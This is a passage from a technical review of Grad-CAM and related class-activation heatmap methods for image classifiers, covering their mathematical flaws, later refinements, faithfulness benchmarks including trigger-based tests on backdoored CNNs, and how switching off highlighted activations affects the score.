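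The theorem gives a lower bound on the average Grad-CAM value at a location, taken over all the random draws. If there are more than 20 filters,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert .$$

Here, $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $\lVert m_{ij}\rVert$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the patch under that location. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and the same formula applies to both halves of the image.

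This happens because each feature map has one channel weight for both halves. The zeros in the lower half make that weight smaller, but the random values from the upper half keep it from being zero. At any location with some activity, the weighted sum of the feature maps is then equally likely to be positive or negative. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem describes this average, so Grad-CAM can still leave some active locations unmarked in a particular network. The theorem requires more than 20 filters only because of a conservative step late in the proof, and the exact expression before that step is positive for any number of filters.

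To check whether the problem persists in deeper, trained networks, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used ImageNet to train a network modelled on VGG-16. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the next layer. The top five rows still depend on pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the model's output.

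The network was still a reasonable classifier. Its first guess was right for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. The researchers say the loss was small because ImageNet photos usually have their subject near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind at the bottom. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper 170 rows of one ImageNet photo to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so the lower animal fell mostly in the unusable part.

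They scored each heatmap by dividing the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of its values in the unusable part by the L2 norm of the whole map. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. On this scale, a perfect method would score 0 and a completely uniform heatmap about 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
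| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

*Average activity in the part of the image that cannot affect the score, from Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Lower is better.*

Every method except HiResCAM marked the unusable part to some extent. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with a feature map and measures how the class score responds, while Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures how far the score falls. Both still apply one weight to each whole feature map, so more accurate weights don't solve the problem.

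Filters work the same way everywhere in an image, so a filter that responds to the upper animal also responds to the lower one. The upper animal can give that filter's feature map a positive weight, which Grad-CAM applies to both animals. The test images were designed to trigger this, and the restriction on the network is extreme. The scores show that the error can occur in a competent classifier, but they don't measure how common it is with ordinary photos and networks.

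The design also guaranteed HiResCAM's perfect score, because the weights for the lower nine rows are zero, which makes the gradients there zero. These zero gradients also cause the opposite error, in which HiResCAM leaves blank areas that may have influenced the prediction. It leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only 24% is unusable. In the 37% in between, pixels can affect the score through the cells above them but never show up in the heatmap.

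### Where the criticism does not apply

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at a network's last convolutional layer if the network applies global average pooling directly to that layer's feature maps and then has one fully connected layer. This is because the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, as in the proof for CAM. Standard versions of ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet have this design, so Draelos and Carin had to modify two of them for their comparison. Much of the published use of Grad-CAM on such networks is therefore unaffected, if the heatmap comes from the layer just before the pooling.

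Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ again if the values are taken just one step earlier in the network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) used EfficientNet, which also ends in global average pooling, but took the values before the last activation function, and the two methods gave different results. If a paper names only the type of network, readers can't tell whether Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients mattered.

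HiResCAM's guarantee also fails when the network has several fully connected layers after the feature maps, as the original VGG-16 does. In such networks, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is certain to highlight only places that raise the score. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that guaranteed this for every network and also distinguished reliably between classes. When a trustworthy explanation is essential, they recommend using either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on a network with a single fully connected layer, because the proof holds in both cases.

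### Later repairs

Grad-CAM++ is the best-known refinement, but it was designed to solve a different problem. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, noticed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a photo contains several of the same class, or covers only part of an object. They explain this with three feature maps of 80 cells, which respond to the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, the channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so whatever only the smaller maps detect nearly disappears from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

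$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\; \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ differ between locations, but the sum is still one number for the whole feature map, so multiplying by it still doesn't change the map's pattern. In the worked example, any positive weight gives the same heatmap after rescaling, with the top left marked most strongly.

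The coefficients may also have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for VGG-16 on 10,000 photos and found them nearly always close to 1/2. A constant factor disappears in the rescaling, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice almost the same as averaging only the positive gradients. A few coefficients were extreme, ranging from about −1.4 million to 560,000, because the formula divides by a number that can be close to zero.

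Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It has one equation per class but many more unknown coefficients, so there is no unique solution. It also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

Evidence is mixed on whether Grad-CAM++ is more faithful than Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how much confidence VGG-16 lost when it received only the highlighted parts of an ImageNet photo. Grad-CAM++ did better, with an average loss of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM. When they also allowed negative gradients, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM, which suggests that the gain comes from using only positive gradients. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated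 Data* (2026) reports the reverse for a hand-sign classifier, with a loss of 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ heatmaps fitted tightly around the fingers and left out context that the classifier needed.

LayerCAM does keep the gradients separate by location, but it uses only the positive ones:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

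In the worked example, this correctly leaves only the bottom right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce finer heatmaps for locating and segmenting objects. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar option in pytorch-grad-cam, which multiplies the gradients by the activations and then removes the negative products. The two methods give different results only where activations can be negative.

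Both versions discard evidence against the class before adding up the channels, which is the same drawback as in Threshold-Grad-CAM.

Discarding the negative gradients may also make the heatmap depend less on what the classifier has learned. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the final classification layer of a brain-scan network with random weights and compared the heatmaps before and after. A faithful heatmap should change a lot, because the network can no longer classify anything. LayerCAM's heatmaps hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.920, compared with 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for HiResCAM. A likely reason is that a random layer still has positive gradients in about half the channels, so LayerCAM highlights wherever the feature maps are active. The test used the last convolutional layer, though LayerCAM is meant to draw on earlier ones too.

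### SVD-Fusion CAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a matrix $G$, with one row per location and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, which assumes that a channel is equally important at every location. HiResCAM uses the matrix unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns ordered by strength, keeps only the strongest one to three, and multiplies the result by the activations, location by location.

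The paper includes a proof about small changes. If the activations change slightly by $\Delta A$, the class score changes by approximately $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$, the sum of each gradient times the change in its activation. A method that uses another matrix $W$ in place of $G$ predicts this change with an error of at most

$$\lVert G - W\rVert \, \lVert \Delta A\rVert .$$

Among all matrices made of a single pattern, the one made of the strongest pattern gives the lowest bound. Grad-CAM's matrix is also made of a single pattern, a uniform one, so its bound is never lower than that. The two bounds are equal only if the strongest pattern is itself uniform, as it is just before global average pooling. HiResCAM is perfect by this measure because $W = G$. Keeping only some of the patterns therefore makes the method less faithful to small changes than HiResCAM, so any advantage it has must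 be in something other than this faithfulness.

That advantage is in localisation. The method also combines heatmaps from a layer with a fine grid and a layer with a coarse grid. The researchers tested it on 859 brain scans with outlined tumours and 1,401 Pascal VOC photos. "Lift" in the table is the share of the heatmap inside the tumour divided by the share of the image that the tumour covers, so a uniform heatmap scores 1. The "peak" columns give the percentage of images in which the heatmap's highest point fell on the annotated object.

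| Method | Lift, brain scans | Peak on tumour | Peak on object, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 89.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 88.2% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 84.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.31 | 43.3% | 94.7% |

*Localisation results from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. Lift is the median over all scans.*

On brain scans, most of the gain in the peak came from adding the second layer. With only the last layer, SVD-Fusion CAM reached 25.8%, almost the same as HiResCAM. The whole procedure took 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

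SVD-Fusion CAM was not clearly more faithful than HiResCAM. The researchers restored an image's pixels in the order given by the heatmap and measured how quickly the score recovered, on a scale where 1 is best. On the brain scans, SVD-Fusion CAM scored 0.847, HiResCAM 0.840 and Grad-CAM 0.823. On the VOC photos, HiResCAM scored 0.854, SVD-Fusion CAM 0.848 and Grad-CAM 0.837. When the researchers deleted pixels from the brain scans, starting with the most important, SVD-Fusion CAM did worse than both other methods. They suspect this test is unreliable because removing scattered bits of tissue produces images too unlike the training data.

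Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differed little in these tests, which suggests that averaging the gradients did limited damage in these two networks. For small targets, the coarse grid can be as serious a problem as the averaging. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, or about nine tenths of one cell in the last layer. The heatmap's peak fell inside them in 1.3% of cases with Grad-CAM and 5.7% with HiResCAM. Adding the finer layer raised this to 27.7%.

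## How Grad-CAM performs as a baseline

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like for an ordinary photo and network. Every test of Grad-CAM therefore has to use a measurable substitute, such as a box a person drew around the object or the change in the class score when pixels are removed. The choice of substitute matters because the same heatmap can pass one test and fail another.

### The original results

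Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM against other methods of its time, including c-MWP, which traces a chosen class back through the network as a series of probabilities.

Grad-CAM correlated more strongly with occlusion (covering an image patch by patch) than the older methods did, but even the best correlation was weak. The rank correlations were 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference. If a photo shows two dogs, covering one of them may barely change the "dog" score, although the network responds to both.

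The pointing game tests localisation by counting a hit when the highest point of a heatmap lies on an annotated object of the right class. The standard version tests only classes present in the photo, so it doesn't penalise a method for highlighting something when the object is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed heatmaps for a classifier's top five predictions and let each method reject a prediction if its heatmap was too weak. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. Because the rules differ, these figures aren't comparable with later pointing scores, such as the 89.0% that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on everyday photos.

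A stricter localisation test requires a box around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept all pixels above 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right.

| Method on VGG-16 | Classification error | Localisation error, top prediction | Localisation error, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |
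| CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Pixel gradients | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% |

*Errors on the ImageNet validation photos, from Selvaraju and colleagues. Lower is better.*

Grad-CAM has a small lead over CAM on the top prediction because CAM's retrained network misclassifies more photos, and each misclassification also counts as a localisation error. Among the photos that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were no better than CAM's at finding objects, with the box right in about 62.5% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM.

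The human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, the version with fine detail, rather than the plain heatmap. In the first study, 43 online workers chose which of two labelled classes an explanation was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a modest result given that guessing would score 50%, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is worse than chance. Adding the Grad-CAM heatmap to deconvolution, another method that produces fine detail, raised their accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%.

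In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photos that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favored VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so people could identify the better network largely without Grad-CAM.

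Studies like these measure what people infer from a heatmap. A person can name the class a heatmap explains, or trust the right network, even if the heatmap misplaces the evidence. Judging by eye is still common, however. According to *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), the work that introduced two adaptations of Grad-CAM to segmentation relied on visual comparison alone.

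### Removing and restoring pixels

Most recent papers measure faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, the tester removes pixels in order of their heatmap value, highest first, and records the model's confidence at each step. The score is the area under this curve. If the heatmap marks what the model relies on, confidence drops early and the area is small. Insertion starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

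The insertion and deletion curves measure different things. Suppose a model can recognise a kitchen from either a kettle or a stove. A heatmap that marks only the kettle does well on insertion, because the kettle alone is enough for a confident answer, but badly on deletion, because the stove remains when the kettle is gone.

Both tests have to replace the missing pixels with something. Black squares may lower the model's confidence simply because the model has never seen such an image. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a basic weakness of such tests. Retraining the model on images with missing pixels makes them familiar, but the results then apply to the retrained model rather than the original. ROAD ("remove and debias") avoids retraining by filling each gap with a mixture of neighbouring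 pixels and some noise.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement for removed patches matters. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested four replacements, including attention masking, which excludes the chosen patches from self-attention and so needs no substitute pixels. As a control, they removed patches in random order.

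| Replacement | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

*Area under the deletion curve, from Poolpol and colleagues. Lower is better.*

The choice of replacement matters because it changes the score for random removal, although Grad-CAM's score hardly changes from row to row. With black patches, random removal destroys the prediction almost as fast as removal guided by Grad-CAM, so the test can barely separate a useful heatmap from a useless one. The black used here was darker than anything in the test scans. Attention masking gives the widest gap between Grad-CAM and random removal.

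HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every row and slightly worse than chance with black patches. The proof in HiResCAM's favour holds for a network with a single fully connected layer after the feature maps. The scan classifier is instead a transformer that also combines information across the slices of a scan, so the proof doesn't guarantee HiResCAM an advantage here.

Average drop, the measure that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to promote Grad-CAM++, works differently. The tester multiplies the image by the rescaled heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts remain, and compares the model's confidence before and after. If $p_n$ is the confidence in the original image $n$ and $p'_n$ the confidence in the masked one, the average drop over $N$ images is

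$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; p_n - p'_n)}{p_n}.$$

A heatmap can have a low average drop, which is meant to indicate a good explanation, without explaining anything. For example, a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere except in one corner pixel leaves the image almost unchanged, so its average drop is close to zero. The measure favours broad heatmaps over tight ones. Eshghi and colleagues describe a composite score, ADCC, that balances average drop against the heatmap's complexity and its coherence, meaning how stable the heatmap is when the method runs again on the masked image.

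Average drop is therefore weak evidence unless other measures support it. They did in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), where Grad-CAM++ had a far larger average drop than Grad-CAM on the hand-sign classifier. The tight Grad-CAM++ heatmaps also scored worse on deletion (0.110 against 0.081) and insertion (0.774 against 0.888), so the broader Grad-CAM heatmaps did fit this classifier better.

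### Grad-CAM against chance

A score of 0.34 on deletion means little until one knows what a random heatmap would get. Several studies from 2026 include that control.

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) is especially useful to compare with the sign-language study because two researchers worked on both. The networks have similar designs and about 0.3 million parameters each, and both studies used 200 test images and blurred the missing pixels. *AgroVisNet* classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd instead of hand signs.

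| Task | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, random | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Breast MRI (attention masking) | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.637 | 0.505 |
| Plant disease | 0.340–0.356* | 0.225 | 0.925–0.932* | 0.902 |

*Grad-CAM against a random order, from Ahmed and Syfullah, Poolpol and colleagues, and Mandal and colleagues. Lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion. \*Range of the scores for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.*

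Grad-CAM wins clearly on hand signs. On plant disease, both it and Grad-CAM++ lose to chance on deletion and win only narrowly on insertion.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the loss to how the evidence is spread. A leaf fills most of the photo, so removing one highlighted region leaves plenty of diseased tissue elsewhere. The form of the random control probably contributes too, because removing scattered pixels spoils the texture of the whole leaf, while following a smooth heatmap removes one patch and leaves the rest intact.

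They conclude that insertion is the more informative measure for such images, and they may be right. But the random order already scores 0.902 on insertion, so almost any sample of the leaf is enough for a confident answer. A lead of 0.03 over that score is weak support for their view that the heatmaps mark the evidence the classifier uses.

On the breast scans, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the seven methods and tied for the best deletion score with gradient attention rollout, which combines attention across layers and weights it by gradients. When Poolpol and colleagues looked only at the first 30% of removed patches, rollout scored slightly better, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so neither method is clearly better. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking might not hold for a more accurate one.

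Their study also shows how much the scores of gradient-based heatmaps depend on the target class. They made a class-independent version of each heatmap by using absolute gradients and averaging over the three outputs. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475 and its insertion score fell from 0.637 to 0.528, both not far from chance. Methods that use only attention, and so cannot take a target class, did better than this version on both measures. Comparing such methods with ordinary Grad-CAM mixes two differences, the formula and whether the method uses a target class.

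In *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images*, Sharma, Hindberg and colleagues (2026) used a harder control. Their classifier grades how clean the bowel is in pictures from a swallowed camera. The control, Random-CAM, weights each of the network's real feature maps by a random number between −1 and 1. It therefore keeps the information about where the network was active and lacks only the information about which channels matter for the class.

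The researchers scored the heatmaps with ROAD on 64 images, comparing the effect of removing the pixels ranked most and least important. Grad-CAM beat Random-CAM on average. But on the 16 images graded "Poor", Random-CAM matched or beat the non-random methods for 7 of the 14 versions of the network, which differed in how many channels the researchers had pruned. Doctors need that category most, since it helps decide whether an examination counts as complete. With only 16 images, this could be partly noise, but it shows that an average over all classes can hide a class where the gradients add little.

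New methods often beat Grad-CAM by wide margins. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), the proposed method beats the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM by 13.4 percentage points on insertion and 24.5 on deletion for bird photos, and by 7.1 and 18.7 points for pet photos. Score-CAM has the best overlap with object masks, so here too the ranking depends on whether the test measures localisation or faithfulness. Without a random baseline, these margins don't show how far the older methods are ahead of chance.

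### Randomising the network

LayerCAM did badly on a version of the random-weights test, one of two checks that Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The original test usually randomizes the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and a method passes if its heatmaps change. The other check trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing real to learn about the classes.

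Grad-CAM passed. Guided Grad-CAM failed, because guided backpropagation draws much the same edges whatever the later layers contain.

Passing the randomisation checks is much weaker evidence for a method than failing them is against it. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on the weights, but it could depend on them in the wrong way. For example, a picture generated from an arbitrary code computed from all the weights would change with every randomisation and still explain nothing. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the plant-disease network passed because they became almost uniform after randomisation, yet they did worse than a random order in the deletion test.

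Yang and colleagues object that randomising the weights changes the model being explained. If the heatmap then looks different, the tester can't easily tell a fault in the method from a real change in the model's behaviour. This is a fair objection to using the checks to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. It has less force against the checks' original purpose of exposing methods whose heatmaps stay the same even though the model no longer works.

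These results also may not apply to a network from an unknown source. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can alter a network to produce misleading Grad-CAM heatmaps while keeping its accuracy.

### Controlling what can affect the score

Tests with a known answer, such as the previous section's test on a network that cannot use the bottom of its image, avoid the problem of substitute pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) also controls which parts of the image a network can use, but without retraining it.

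They put four ImageNet photos together in a 2 × 2 grid, choosing photos that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The localisation score for photo $i$ is the share of all positive heatmap values that falls inside it:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the set of pixels in photo $i$. A uniform heatmap scores 0.25, and a perfect heatmap scores 1.

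In the simplest version, which Rao and colleagues took from earlier work, the network takes the whole grid as input. This makes a low score hard to interpret. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's score for the other, so a heatmap that marks both could be faithful.

The researchers' own test, DiFull, prevents the other three photos in the grid from affecting a photo's class score. Each photo passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classifier. The researchers also put two photos of the same class in opposite corners. A method that tracks the model's computation should mark only the photo connected to the score being explained, while a method that responds to features of the class will mark both.

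Grad-CAM marked both. At the last layer, Grad-CAM and the other methods that give each feature map a single weight scored lower in DiFull than in the ordinary grid. LayerCAM, which keeps gradients separate by location, avoided the error. Methods that multiply gradients by activations without averaging scored almost perfectly. The design guarantees this, as it did for HiResCAM on the unusable part of the image.

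Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short final part of the network, while pixel-based methods start from the image and explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the last spatial layer of two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

At the last layer, two methods that are noisy at pixel level localised about as well as Grad-CAM in the ordinary grid. One multiplies each activation by its gradient, as HiResCAM does. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Grad-CAM did poorly when applied to early layers. Much of its apparent superiority over these methods therefore came from the choice of layer.

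Smoothness explains part of Grad-CAM's remaining advantage. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level heatmaps from integrated gradients with a filter 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels. On VGG-11, the blurred heatmaps localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they cover the whole network. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. Blurring the product of input and gradient helped on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which re-centres the activations.

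DiFull can show that a heatmap marks a region that could not have affected the output, but not whether it marks the right pixels inside the connected photo, because we don't know which pixels those are, just as we don't in any other image.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can get closer to a complete answer by training a network to respond to a pattern they choose. They add a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some training images and label those images with a target class. The resulting network, called backdoored or trojaned, learns to predict that class whenever the trigger appears.

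*What Do You See?* (2020) scores heatmaps against the known trigger area. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) argues for the same kind of test because finding a trigger resembles the debugging that engineers want heatmaps for, the test needs no human trials, and one trained network can be used to test many methods.

Grad-CAM's record with planted triggers is mixed. *Explainability Matters* (2021) applied it to chest X-rays with a trigger over the breastbone. With the trigger present, the heatmap from the last convolutional layer shifted towards that area throughout training, and the heatmap from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely. In *MISA* (2021), a paper on defending networks against triggers, the part of the Grad-CAM heatmap above 0.8 contained clean image features and missed the main part of the trigger. The defence also caught far fewer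 triggered images when it used Grad-CAM instead of the paper's own finer heatmaps.

The two results are compatible. A heatmap that moves to the breastbone gives a doctor reason to be suspicious even if its position is only roughly right, but cutting out the trigger requires its outline. In a 224 × 224 image, a trigger of 20 × 20 pixels covers about one and a half cells of a 14 × 14 heatmap, so a heatmap that is off by one cell can miss most of the trigger.

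Grad-CAM might highlight a trigger only because it is conspicuous. Clark and colleagues found that five other explanation methods highlighted a watermark even in networks trained without watermarks. The tester should therefore also run Grad-CAM on a clean network with the same triggered image, and count a hit on the trigger only if the clean network's heatmap doesn't highlight it.

Yang and colleagues criticise the early trigger benchmarks for a related reason. Those tests did not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed answer, and measuring the overlap of two areas is a blunt way to score a heatmap. Their successor, BackX, scores the heatmap by whether it can undo the trigger. If $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the trigger, and $S$ a mask with the value 1 for the most highlighted pixels and 0 elsewhere, the repaired image is

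$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the heatmap found the trigger, the repair removes it and the original answer returns. The test checks both that the target class loses its score and that the correct class regains it, because a method might otherwise do well by disrupting the model in some unrelated way.

This test avoids the main weakness of deletion tests because the substitute pixels come from the real photo, so the repaired image lies between two images that the network can already handle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-removed trigger may still be slightly unfamiliar to the network. A more basic limit is that researchers chose the trigger and made it strong enough to control the answer. Ordinary decisions draw on many weaker features at once, and a method that finds a trigger may not be able to separate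 them.

### What a fair baseline needs

A comparison with Grad-CAM should use the same layer for every method, or at least report results at several layers. Otherwise it compares a new method that explains the network from the pixels onward with one that explains only the end of the network.

When Grad-CAM is the baseline, every method should explain the same target score. If a method cannot take a target class, it should be compared with a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't use one, as in the breast MRI study. The methods must also treat negative values the same way, because Yang and colleagues show that taking absolute values can change which regions a method highlights.

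Averaging all heatmaps to the same resolution before scoring them, such as the last layer's 14 × 14 grid, removes the advantage that smooth heatmaps have over noisy ones. A separate test at full resolution can show whether a finer heatmap contains information that the coarse one lacks.

A random map should go through the same procedure as the Grad-CAM heatmap, with the same replacement for missing pixels. Scattered random pixels are a poor match for a smooth heatmap, as the leaf photos suggest. A heatmap from another image is similarly smooth, and randomly weighting the network's own feature maps gives an even stricter control.

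The last control is a plain edge map, computed from the photo alone. Objects usually have more edges than the background, so an edge map can highlight the object without any information about the network. In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM behaved much like an edge detector at the first stage of the network, responding to every contour in the photo. If a heatmap scores no better than the edge map, its score is not evidence that the heatmap reflects the network's decision.

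## What happens when the highlighted activations are switched off

Deletion curves remove parts of an image to grade a heatmap. The same kind of removal can also test the model, for example by checking whether a classifier would still predict "nurse" without the face that the heatmap highlights. The result depends on exactly what the user switches off.

### Three interventions

With a Grad-CAM heatmap, a user can hide the highlighted pixels, zero the activations at the highlighted cells, or zero the channels with the largest weights.

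Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 at the cells where the heatmap is above a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere, and let $M$ be the same mask enlarged to the size of the image. Hiding pixels replaces the image $x$ with

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot r,$$

where $r$ is a filler, such as plain grey. The network then processes $x'$ from the start. Everything visible in the area disappears, including its colour, texture and shape. Cells outside the mask change too, because each cell depends on a wide area of the image.

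Zeroing cells leaves the image alone and changes the chosen layer:

$$A'^{k}_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\quad\text{for every channel } k.$$

Switching off the highlighted activations removes every property the layer represents at those cells, but only from that layer onwards. Neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image, so they may still carry information about the object. In a vision transformer, self-attention may already have copied that information to distant patches or to the class token.

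Zeroing channels uses the channel weights and ignores the positions in the heatmap. If $T$ is the set of channels with the largest weights, then

$$A'^{k}_{ij} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k\in T\\ A^k_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\quad\text{for every cell } (i,j).$$

Zeroing a channel removes its activations everywhere in the image, including places that the heatmap leaves dark. It may also remove more than one property. If a filter responds to both blue feathers and blue water, zeroing its channel removes both responses.

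The first worked example had two feature maps with class weights 2 and −1. Changing the bottom right of the second map from 0 to 2 makes these interventions give different results. The class score is then 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and Grad-CAM still highlights the top left and bottom right. Zeroing those two cells in both maps lowers the score to −1. Zeroing the first channel, which has the larger weight, lowers it to −1.5, because the second channel's value in the bottom right still reduces the score.

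### Forecasting the fall in score

The gradient gives an estimate of these effects without running the network again. For small changes to the activations, the class score changes by approximately the sum of each gradient times the change in its activation:

$$y(A') \approx y(A) + \sum_{k,i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\big(A'^k_{ij}-A^k_{ij}\big).$$

Setting an activation to zero changes it by $-A^k_{ij}$. If $R$ is the set of removed entries, the forecast is therefore

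$$y(A)-y(A') \approx \sum_{(k,i,j)\in R}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

This is a first-order forecast because it uses the slope of the score and ignores any curvature. If $R$ contains all the channels at one cell, the forecast is HiResCAM's value for that cell. If $R$ is a whole channel, the forecast is the sum of gradient times activation over that channel's feature map.

Grad-CAM's weighted feature map adds up to $\alpha_k\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$, which uses the average gradient in place of the separate ones. The two sums differ by the covariance between the gradients and the activations:

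$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij} = \alpha_k\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + Z\,\text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k},\,A^k\right).$$

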